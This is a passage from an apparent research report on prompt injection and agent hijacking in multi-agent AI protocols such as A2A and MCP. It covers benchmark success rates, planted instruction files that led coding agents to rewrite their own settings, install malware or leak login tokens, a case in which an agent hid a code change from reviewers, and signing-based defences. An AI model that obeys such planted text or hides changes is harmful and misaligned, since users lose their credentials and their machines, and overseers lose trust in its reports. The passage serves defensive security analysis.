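Google fixed the problem but declined to pay a reward because a person still had to accept the code. Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, the project added a new pair of agents with the same weakness, and the second agent held longer-lived credentials. Pillar Security calls the case the first practical exploitation of one agent by another in a production system. The vulnerable setup was in production, but Lisichkin demonstrated the full attack on a copy.

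The check on the second agent established which account had posted the comment, but not who had caused the sorting agent to write it. The sorting agent had become a confused deputy. Checking agents only when they join a system would not have prevented this, because the sorting agent was honest when the project set it up.

### What A2ASecBench measured

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides the most widely applicable success rates for attacks on A2A systems. The researchers built their test system from the A2A project's official sample code. A host agent passed the user's requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing its instructions, tools and Agent Cards. For every attack except capability cloaking, they ran 100 trials in each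 domain.

The six attacks are:

- **Card spoofing.** An attacker publishes near copies of a genuine Agent Card.
- **Capability cloaking.** An agent's card lists harmless abilities, but the agent behaves differently once it has work.
- **Cyclic tasks.** A request makes two agents depend on each other's results, so that they keep revising them without finishing.
- **Half-open task flooding.** Many incomplete requests leave tasks waiting for an answer that never comes, which uses up the system's capacity.
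- **Request forgery.** A request contains a link to an address inside a remote agent's private network. The agent can reach the address although the attacker cannot, and it returns what it finds.
- **Script injection through artifacts.** A remote agent returns a document with a hidden script, which might run when the user's browser displays it.

The table shows who carries out each attack in the benchmark, what counts as success, and the results with and without a guardrail.

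| Attack | Attacker | What counts as success | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publisher of false cards | The model does not choose the original card | 82% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Remote agent | The system does not notice the cloaked agent | 100% | Not tested |
| Cyclic tasks | User | The agents loop without finishing | 100% | 66–73% |
| Half-open task flooding | User | Waiting tasks exceed a limit and disrupt service | 100% | 85–91% |
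| Request forgery | User | A marker from the private address comes back | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | Remote agent | A document containing a marker reaches the client | 100% | 91–94% |

These rates should not be averaged or ranked, because success is defined differently for each attack. Cyclic tasks and half-open task flooding deny service rather than make the agents pursue an attacker's aim. In request forgery, the user is the attacker and the remote agent's owner is the victim. Only the other three involve a hostile agent or a false card.

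The spoofing result is much less alarming than it looks. Each model had to pick the one original from about ten almost identical cards, so a random choice would have failed about 90% of the time. The five models tested failed 82% of the time on average, slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues also report failure rates of 76%, 87% and 95% with three, five and seven lookalikes, compared with the 75%, 83% and 88% expected from random choice.

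The models also had little reason to prefer the original. Some copies differed only in a version number or in one letter replaced by a lookalike from another alphabet. Of the nine kinds of copy Li and colleagues describe, only one changed the address to which the orchestrator would send the work. Choosing any of the others would have counted as a successful attack, even though the task would still have gone to the genuine agent. The test shows that a model cannot reliably authenticate a card by reading it, but it does not show that attackers can divert 82% of tasks.

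In the cloaking test, one remote agent invented its answers and inflated the numbers. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance. The agent's instructions were to label its output as fabricated, yet the system did not react. This is good evidence that the host agent did not check the results it received. It is weaker evidence about secret sabotage, because a user who saw the label would know something was wrong.

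For script injection, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the document containing the script arrived, whether or not the script ran. They placed the script in a section marked as program code, which browsers and chat applications normally display as text. An application that cleans documents before displaying them could therefore have failed the test despite being safe.

Sample code is also an easy target because it is written to show developers how a protocol works. A finished product might limit how many times agents can revise a result, close unanswered tasks after a few minutes and block links to private addresses. These are ordinary software checks that do not depend on the model's judgement. The 100% rates show that the samples lacked such checks, which matters if developers copy the code into real products, but they do not measure how many products are vulnerable.

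Li and colleagues recreated the attacks in two other settings. On ANP, spoofing succeeded in 98% of trials and the other five attacks succeeded in every trial. On LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, they could test only cyclic tasks, request forgery and script injection, because LangGraph has no step for discovering agents and does not expose tasks that are waiting for input. All three attacks succeeded in every trial. The similar results suggest that the missing checks are common to many agent systems, not just A2A.

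The guardrail was NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA software that screens an AI application's inputs and outputs. It worked best against request forgery, where a link to a private address is easy to recognise. It did little against half-open task flooding, probably because each request looks harmless and only the number of them is suspicious. The researchers placed the guardrail between the user and the system, so it did not inspect the messages between agents. A guardrail between the host and the remote agents might do better. The researchers did not report how often NeMo Guardrails blocked legitimate requests.

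### When a successful attack does harm

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks to the end of the task. A benchmark that stops when an attack gets through cannot show whether later agents would have caught it. In one of the paper's examples, a coordinator must check whether someone has approved a batch of payments. A malicious agent changes its own description so that the coordinator asks it instead of the proper service. The attack has succeeded at that step, but it does harm only if the agent handling the payments accepts the answer, and that agent might instead check the approval records and hold the batch.

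The team created 975 tasks, each in a malicious and a harmless version, across A2A, ANP and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes messages through a central coordinator. The attacker was a legitimate participant with ordinary permissions. The table gives the range of averages for three models, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Protocol | Attacks that succeeded locally | Local successes that changed the task's outcome |
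|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98–100% | 83–86% |
| ANP | 87–92% | 63–81% |
| BCS | 72–91% | 82–97% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On ANP, false claims in a message reached their target 89–97% of the time but changed the outcome in only 7–19% of those cases, because later agents usually asked for evidence or checked the claims. Attacks that changed where BCS sent a message succeeded only 48–67% of the time, but every success changed the outcome, because no later agent corrected the error once the task had gone to the wrong agent. Ranking these attacks by local success alone would therefore put the one that changed fewer outcomes first.

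Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks, at each handover, whether an agent has the authority for what its message would cause. On finance tasks over A2A with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced local success from 91% to 48%, and the share of those successes that did harm from 72% to 20%. The share of task pairs that finished fell from 99% to 96%. The drop was larger elsewhere, and in one group of BCS tasks only 77% finished. The tasks were simulations, and the same model ran the agents and judged the less clear-cut outcomes, so the agents and the judge may have shared some mistakes.

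After a harmful run, the researchers asked a model to identify the responsible agent from the logs. They scored the model from 0 to 100, deducting points for missed culprits and false accusations. It scored 20 with the records A2A normally produces, 0 with ANP's and 69 with BCS's. The A2A records showed what agents had advertised and exchanged, but often not why the orchestrator had chosen an agent or which later agent had relied on that agent's answer. When the researchers added this information, the scores rose to 100 for A2A, 94 for ANP and 93 for BCS.

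## Have real systems been hijacked, and how likely is an attack to succeed now?

Attackers have hijacked agents outside the laboratory, but public reports describe many more demonstrations than attacks with victims. News coverage often mixes three kinds of evidence. Attacks found in use show what attackers are trying to do, but often not whether they succeeded. Demonstrations on live products, such as the WhatsApp and GitHub ones, show that an attack can work on software people already run. Laboratory tests such as *A2ASecBench* give success rates, but only for the attacks and set-up the researchers chose.

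### The planted file in a Downloads folder

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code look for an instruction file, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the folder where the user starts them. Developers use this file to explain how a project works, and the agent treats its contents as instructions. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The planted file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a coding agent following it tried to install a package that belonged to a known malware campaign. The attacker had hijacked the agent, but Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran.

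Forever then ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that when Codex was given any task in that folder, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The file's length and dull tone seem to matter, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

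The researchers also tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file they wrote. The file presented a small settings change as connecting to the company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. Markovic reports that the researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex.

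The title of Forever's report says that attackers are placing these files from the web, but nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without the user's approval. In its demonstration, the download starts when the visitor clicks away from the page. The user then has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows the file only if the user has worked in that folder before.

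The number of people at risk is also unclear. Forever says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but in another that half of the companies it measured have employees who use coding agents at all. As KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out, Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents behave as designed. That seems too pessimistic, since either company could make its agent ask before following an instruction file in Downloads.

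### Other attacks found in use

In the best-confirmed case, the attacker was a cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, which has admitted what it did. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer reported in early December that ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool were returning errors with instructions for an AI agent. The instructions called for information that wasn't needed to answer the queries: the user's login name and public internet address, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools.

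Alibaba Cloud said the responses were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending them as prompts. The developer handed over nothing, and no evidence has emerged that any agent complied. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the response with a single request that carried the tool's exact identifier. The Hacker News suggests that an earlier hour of heavy use may have caused the developer's set-up to be flagged. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so a check of the sender's identity would have accepted the instructions as genuine.

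Criminals have planted text for more familiar aims, such as fraud and theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites another study that verified ten cases aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. These findings show what the attackers wanted, but not whether any agent obeyed the planted text.

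Some real attacks involve agents but are not hijacks in the sense used here. Check Point Research describes GlassWorm, malware that copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 repositories, and another worm that installed itself permanently in Claude Code and other coding tools. Both spread as running code, so they are not evidence that models obeyed planted text. In a breach of Mexican government agencies, the attacker jailbroke their own agent by putting hacking instructions in its CLAUDE.md, the same kind of file used in Forever's case. Google Cloud describes a project file that an analyst confirmed as malicious and that Google Threat Intelligence linked to a tracked attacker. That file works through a code editor and needs no model.

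None of these cases shows one agent misdirecting another. The closest to an attack on a deployed multi-agent system is the malicious Agent Card that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found on the open web, but they did not show that it fooled anyone. Victims could easily miss such attacks because of the sparse logs the NSA criticized, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare.

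### How common are the attempts?

The available figures count quite different things, and most come from companies that sell protection or data about threats.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,387 injections | Text in web pages and server responses that gives instructions to AI models | Whether any agent read or obeyed it | University researchers and an independent researcher |
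| Nearly 1% of observed prompts in May 2026 | Long prompts that Check Point's software flagged as malicious | Whether the flags were correct and the attacks worked | Check Point, which sells AI security |
| 40% of 10,000 MCP servers | Servers in which Check Point found a security weakness | Whether an attacker could reach or exploit them | Check Point |
| 12,520 exposed MCP services | Services that Censys could find from the internet in April 2026 | How many required a login | Censys, which sells internet scanning data |

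The first figure comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of these measurements. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches in groups and individually to remove innocent ones, such as articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The other 3,312 came from targeted searches of two services that scan the internet, so they do not belong in an estimate of how common injections are.

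Much of this text has little to do with theft. Site owners themselves wrote about 81% of the injections in the web archive, often to disrupt or identify AI programs that copy their pages. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect content, 3,000 to identify bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. About 99% openly tried to replace the model's task, but this figure is hard to interpret because a search for typical injection phrases will find open commands and miss a false error message or a planted file that looks like engineering notes. The total therefore probably undercounts the attacks that matter most to multi-agent systems.

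Check Point's figure is better evidence of a rise in malicious prompts than of how common they are. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly stable. Long prompts are more typical of agents that read web pages and documents, so Check Point Research suggests that indirect prompt injection is becoming a practical threat. But agents were also reading more outside material over this period, and longer texts give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The report's text gives the rate as a share of everything observed, but its chart shows a median rate for each prompt length, so it is unclear what the rate is a share of.

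Counts of software flaws are an even less direct measure. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 AI-related flaws publicly disclosed in 2025, about 35% more than the year before. This number would rise if more researchers looked for flaws, even if products were becoming safer.

### Weaknesses shown on live products

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated an attack on agents that people use to find security flaws. It tested Claude Code with three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess a third-party software library. The library's README, an ordinary introductory file, recommended running a security-checking script (The Hacker News, 2026). The agent treated this as part of its task and ran the script, which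 started the attacker's program without showing the user an approval prompt.

Most earlier attacks of this kind used configuration files. Check Point Research found that a setting hidden in a project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project, and that a related file could start a malicious MCP server without a warning. Another flaw let attackers route a developer's session through their own server and capture login tokens. Anthropic fixed these flaws, but patching the software that loads files does not stop attackers from persuading the agent. Forever's test file achieved the same token theft by getting the agent to change the setting itself, and the AI Now attack needed no special configuration file.

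A library already running on the machine can also write the instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised library that detects it is running inside Codex and creates an AGENTS.md file. Codex then adds a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leaves the change out of its summary for reviewers. The attacker in this scenario can already run code, but the hijack puts a change into the developer's own project and helps hide it.

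An agent's interface can be weak even if the model resists injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the company Manifold Security found a way for any other browser extension to control Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real. Another extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on the mode that lets the assistant act without asking.

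Two demonstrations reached computers that the researchers did not own. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. Many had files that give guidance to language models, and 120 of these files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. They received the first response within an hour. A response shows only that some machine ran the package, and that machine may have been a security scanner, since scanners also run new packages. In the other demonstration, Tenet Security's agentjacking test, agents at more than 100 companies ran harmless test code.

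### How often do attacks on current models succeed?

Attack success rates for current models vary between tests. Besides Forever's tests, two laboratory studies of coding agents found high rates. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to fix reported problems whose text or linked material contains an attack. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) covers tests in which agents set up a project from a README containing hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found much lower rates when they gave 13 models web pages to summarise.

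| Test | Task | Success rate | One agent or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Benchmark tasks shared among specialists | 0% on GPT-5.5, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 | Several |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarising web pages | Up to 8% on plain text, 0.2–1.1% with the page's structure kept | One model |
| Forever Security | Any task in a folder with a planted file | Over 90% on Codex, about 50% on Claude Code | One |
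| *IssueTrojanBench* | Fixing a reported software problem | 79% | One |
| README tests | Setting up a software project | Up to 85% | One |

Much of this range probably comes from how well the attack fits the task. A command in a web page is out of place when the user wants a summary, whereas a coding agent is supposed to follow an instruction file and often has to run commands from a README. For example, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted, but the AI Now Institute got it to run an attacker's program by making the program look like part of a security review.

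The tests with the highest success rates involve single coding agents, so they are weak evidence of how often an orchestrator would pass an attack on. The benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues covers teams of agents, but it is a poor guide to attacks like Wang and Mannby's forged records, which contain no instructions.

### Why a low rate can still be a high risk

An attacker can usually try more than once, and may need only one success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

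1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 100, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. For *p*, the table uses 1% and the lowest and highest rates from Khodayari and colleagues.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
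| 8% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Here *n* counts only the hostile texts that an agent reads. An attacker can easily send someone's email assistant 100 messages. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% still helps, because the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose one attack text in 100 always works on a certain agent and the others never do. An attacker who picks one text at random has a 1% chance of success, and sending that same text 100 times leaves the chance at 1%. Sending 100 texts, each picked at random, raises it to about 63%. The number of different attacks matters more than the number of messages, and large collections of attacks are often variations on a much smaller number of originals. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, and the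 696 attacks in *IssueTrojanBench* come from six original problem reports. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a related problem in training, where adding more attack examples left agents easier to hijack.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failure, as Lisichkin did when the sorting agent ignored the first request. A malicious remote agent can learn this way within a single conversation. But a company that notices the first few attempts may block the rest.

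If a million people's agents read a page containing an attack, and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacks is 2,000, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents use the same model, the attack may fail on nearly all of them or succeed on a very large number at once.

Assuming that agents in a team fail independently can make an attack look much too difficult, because an agent that believes a false report gives the next agent a false report of its own. If an attack had to mislead three agents, each with a 10% chance of being fooled, it would have a 0.1% chance of success if their failures were independent. But in Wang and Mannby's simulated chain, a misled worker's error nearly always reached the final conclusion, so the attacker's chance of corrupting the result was almost as high as the chance of misleading the worker.

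## How far would common interface standards help?

A common standard could set requirements for everyone where MCP and A2A leave the choice to developers. It could cover how to check identities, protect messages, tell similar tools apart, announce changes and keep logs.

Common interface standards would help considerably but would not solve the whole problem. In the catalogue by Shen and colleagues, signed descriptions and proof of identity are the main defence against about a third of MCP threats. Instructions hidden in a tool's results fall outside that third, because a legitimate tool can return them over a secure connection.

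### What common rules would fix

Common standards would most clearly help where message protection is optional. If ACP had required signatures, the receiving software would have rejected the messages that Louck and colleagues altered.

A common standard could require every tool's full name to include its maker's verified web domain. The client's software could then tell similarly named tools apart instead of leaving the model to guess, as happened in the name-collision tests by Yang and colleagues. A user could still connect a server from a lookalike domain by mistake.

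A standard could require every client to pin approved tool descriptions and ask the user for approval again if one changes. This rule would have to apply to clients because a malicious server would ignore it.

The NSA wants developers to log the exact inputs of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. The best evidence that common records would help is the test by Liu and colleagues, in which a model identified the responsible agent far more reliably when it had fuller logs. Better logs help after an attack but may do little to prevent one.

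Even where a standard exists, many products do not follow it. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online directory, lists 421 providers that publish an agent card at A2A's usual address. Of those cards, 258 (61%) conform to version 1.0.0. A client that accepts the others has to infer what some fields mean, and two clients may interpret the same field differently.

### One signed message

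Suppose an orchestrator wants an outside storage company's agent to save a summary of a web page. The page's author has hidden an instruction to share the user's folder with a stranger, and the browsing agent has copied it into the summary. The orchestrator puts the summary into a message.

MCP relies on encrypted connections to protect messages, and the NSA points out that the protocol has no built-in way to detect altered ones. Encryption protects each connection separately, so an agent that relays a message has to decrypt it first and could change it before sending it on. The NSA therefore recommends adding a signature to sensitive messages, along with an expiry time and information for detecting replays, which are copies that an attacker resends.

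In a typical scheme, the orchestrator's software adds the expiry time and a unique number to the message, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes. It signs the hash with a private key that only the orchestrator holds. The storage company's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. It accepts the message if three conditions hold:

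V(k, m, s) = 1, t ≤ e, and n ∉ N

Here V is the signature check, k is the orchestrator's public key, m is the message and s is the signature. The current time is t, the expiry time is e, the message's unique number is n, and the set of numbers the software has already seen is N.

The expiry time keeps N small because the software can delete a number once its message has expired. If messages last five minutes and 100 arrive each second, it has to store about 30,000 numbers. Ghumare notes that A2A allows an agent to deliver the same notification more than once, so a receiver should ignore the extra copies without assuming an attack.

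The orchestrator also has to check whether the storage company's Agent Card is genuine before it sends anything. The table shows what happens to the message with the hidden instruction.

| Check | What it proves | Attack it stops | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's signature | The holder of the orchestrator's key signed exactly this text | Somebody alters the message on the way | Passes, because the orchestrator did send it |
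| Expiry time | The message is recent | Somebody sends an old copy next week | Passes, because the message is new |
| Replay check | The storage company has not handled this message before | Somebody sends a second copy straight away | Passes, because this is the first copy |
| Signed Agent Card | The holder of a trusted key published the card | A lookalike card diverts the work | Passes, because the orchestrator has found the right company |

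None of these checks depends on what the text means. The orchestrator's software signs whatever the model has written, including the hidden instruction. Signing could even make matters worse if the storage company's developers have told their agent to trust signed requests. The same limit appeared outside the laboratory in the Alibaba Cloud case, where the certificate was valid.

The NSA advises developers to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component they have vetted. It suggests limiting each output's length, scanning for forbidden words and looking for hidden prompts, but warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature. A scan for commands would miss forged records like those of Wang and Mannby.

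Signing the web page as well would help investigators more than it would help the storage company. The browsing agent wrote a new summary, so a hash of the page would not match the summary. The signatures could prove that the agent received the page, but they couldn't show which sentence of the summary came from the page.

A2A does not yet transmit even the simpler parts of this history. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how the cloud data company Eon moved three specialist agents behind the protocol. Eon's engineers would choose A2A again, but they found that it did not transmit the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer.

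### What a signed Agent Card proves

A2A introduced a field for card signatures in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check them. The publisher first writes the card in a canonical form, in which the same content always produces the same characters, and then signs it. Both sides must follow the same steps, because a genuine card will fail the check if one program removes fields that hold default values and the other keeps them.

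The signature is meant to stop an attacker from copying a trusted card and changing only the address where clients send work, since the original signature would not match the altered card. But if the attacker signs the copy with a new key and tells clients where to find that key, the signature will be mathematically valid. Ghumare therefore says that signing establishes a card's integrity but leaves the client to decide whether to trust the publisher's identity. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a company that sells gateway software, lists what must be decided: whose signatures to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and how to handle withdrawn keys.

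An attacker might also delete the signature. According to the same guide, the specification says that publishers may sign their cards and that clients should verify signatures when present. A client that does only this may accept an unsigned copy, because there is no signature to verify. A2A's official Python software rejects unsigned cards if the developer has switched verification on.

AG2's *card signing*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent framework, describes a more thorough client. Once a developer turns on signature checking, AG2 checks every card the client takes in, including cards from a registry or an old copy on disk. It accepts a card if at least one of its signatures is valid, so a publisher can change keys without interrupting service. But a thief with the old key can keep signing cards until clients stop trusting that key.

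Signatures would work well against the lookalike cards in *A2ASecBench* if the client had a list of trusted keys. Its software could then discard the copies before the model had to choose. Signatures would do nothing about the malicious card that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found, because its publisher could sign that text as easily as any other.

### A fuller design, with unknown costs

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes a design for the telecommunications company Orange that uses cryptography to authenticate agents as well as sign their messages. A shared ledger holds each agent's identifier and public keys, and a trusted issuer gives the agent a short-lived credential for one task. Both agents prove who they are before either sends a message, whereas an ordinary web connection usually authenticates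 only the server. The sender then puts the message in a signed envelope that stays intact when other agents relay it.

The envelope uses a compact binary format because signatures can fail with the more common JSON format. An agent that reads a JSON message and writes it out again may change the spacing or the order of the fields. This changes the hash but not the content, so the next agent rejects a genuine message.

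The most ambitious part is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The issuer of a task sets a policy, such as one on the format or subject of messages. The sending agent attaches a proof that its message satisfies the policy, and the receiver can check the proof without seeing confidential data.

This comes closer to checking content than a signature does, but Budzyn and colleagues state that hallucinated or malicious results will still produce a valid proof if they conform to the policy. A policy for the storage example might require a text file under a certain size, and the summary with the hidden instruction would qualify. A stricter policy could forbid hidden instructions, but that would require a reliable way to recognise them, and the proof could then show only that the message had passed that test.

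The design also includes a service that scores each agent on measures such as its speed, its costs and how often its proofs pass. The orchestrator gives risky tasks only to agents with high scores. Scoring might catch an agent that starts behaving oddly, but it would be less useful against an honest agent that relays one planted sentence while doing its normal work.

Budzyn and colleagues did not measure what any of this costs. They describe the work as mainly theoretical and leave open whether it would scale or slow agents down too much. Some of the components have known costs, however:

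| Component | Known or expected cost |
|---|---|
| Signatures that resist quantum computers | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes each, against 64 for a common current type |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Milliseconds to check, but slow to generate |
| Proofs from several agents in a chain | The message grows with each agent that adds one |
| Withdrawing a credential through the ledger | A short delay in which the agent may still open new connections |

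If five agents each added a quantum-resistant signature, the signatures alone would take at least 12,100 bytes, compared with 320 for the current type. That could matter for a drone on a weak radio link, but probably not for two agents in data centres, where a model's reply takes much longer than sending the extra bytes. Ordinary signatures and expiry times add little overhead and are well understood. The proofs are the part most likely to cause long delays, and a malicious result can still pass if it fits the policy.

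### Who is writing the standards

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. It started in December 2025 and, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), accepted A2A in August 2026. It also hosts AGENTS.md, the instruction-file format that an attacker used in the Downloads folder case. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 member organisations by 22 October. Its founding announcement lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its highest-level members.

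Other projects address narrower questions. The Linux Foundation has also taken in the Agent Name Service, which is for finding agents and verifying their identity. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity cryptographically to the websites they visit. AIPREF lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, but does not enforce those preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, also works on AI, and Flanagan found less duplication between the two organisations than one might expect.

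Ecma International, best known for the standard behind JavaScript, published standards for its Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies.

The newest group's proposal is the least concrete. In December 2026, OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and Nvidia published a letter under the name Interoperable Context. They want users to be able to move their documents, instructions and skills (reusable sets of instructions) from one agent to another, and they commit to supporting existing standards and developing new ones together. The letter contains no technical rules and nothing about signatures, agent identity or prompt injection.

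None of these bodies can force a private company to adopt its work. A "must" in the MCP or A2A specification binds only developers who want their products to conform. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Large companies have more practical power, since the maker of a popular assistant could block it from connecting to servers that lack the required protections.

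The standards that matter most for hijacking, those for identity and delegation, are also the least settled. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared downloads, development activity and other public data as of 19 November, and found that developers had largely converged on MCP for tools and A2A for communication, while several approaches to identity and delegation were still competing. Web Bot Auth, the most downloaded identity project, identifies the agent making a request but not whom the agent is acting for or what that person authorised, so a confused deputy would pass its check. Edwards runs two identity companies and so has an interest in describing this gap, though the production experience at Eon is consistent with the finding.

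### Reasons to be wary of standards

Standardising early can make a weak design hard to change. A2A's maintainers had already released version 1.0 as stable when Lotfi and colleagues found its weaknesses, so any correction that changes the protocol's messages will require many organisations to update their software.

A2A's move to version 1.0 showed how slowly a common standard can change. Ghumare says the new version broke every program that read version 0.3 messages. The official software kits for different languages are released at different times, and the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification was final. In the meantime, developers run compatibility modes that keep the old rules in use. Still, the maintainers did make the change, so early adoption has not completely prevented A2A from changing. A private protocol could also contain the same flaw, and fewer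 researchers would be looking for it.

A second objection is that a shared format gives all its users the same weaknesses. In August 2026, OpenAI and four other companies published Agent Plugins, a common package for MCP servers and skills. The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents* describes the appeal as "build once, run anywhere". The same portability would help someone distributing a malicious plugin. The Interoperable Context letter promotes this portability for instructions too. If a company keeps one set of instructions for all its agents, an attacker who can edit it reaches every agent at once.

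Variety protects less against planted text than this objection implies. A hostile web page gives its instructions in ordinary language, and an agent may follow them whichever protocol delivers the text. Li and colleagues also easily recreated their A2A attacks on ANP and LangGraph. Variety is more useful against ordinary bugs, such as the flaw in mcp-remote, because an attack on one program may not work on another. But when many products share a program, its developers can fix them all with one update, if users install it.

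The strongest objection is that developers often ignore optional security, as many do with authorization in MCP. A2A requires encrypted connections in production but lets the developer choose the signing algorithm, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an online reference. A standard with many options leaves developers with the same choices they had before, and may make an unprotected product look more trustworthy because it "supports" the standard. To remove the choice, the specification has to require the protection, the official software has to turn it on by default, and the conformance tests have to fail products that accept an unsigned or expired message. A2A already has a test kit that could include such checks.

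### Does the comparison with HTTPS hold?

The NSA's comparison of MCP with early web protocols suggests a hopeful precedent. The web began with HTTP, which sends pages without protection. HTTPS added encryption and a certificate that ties the connection to a domain name. For years, many websites used HTTPS only for logins and payments. It became normal after free certificates appeared and browser makers started warning users about pages without it.

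The adoption of HTTPS does offer a parallel. HTTPS was available long before most sites used it, and pressure from a handful of browser makers led them to adopt it. The companies that make the most popular AI assistants could apply similar pressure, and several of them are leading members of the Agentic AI Foundation.

HTTPS is a weaker comparison for how much protection a common standard would give agents. An HTTPS certificate shows that a browser has reached a particular domain, but a fraudster can get a valid one for a domain they own. Browsers separately enforce a rule that normally stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. Agents have no equivalent rule to separate sources inside the model's context window. A web page usually goes from a server to a reader, whereas an agent may rewrite what it receives and send it on under its own signature.

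SQL injection is a closer precedent for planted instructions. HTTPS did not stop it, because an encrypted connection still delivered the attacker's database command intact. Parameterised queries worked because they changed how the receiving software handled input.

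## How can permissions be scoped so that a hijacked agent does little harm?

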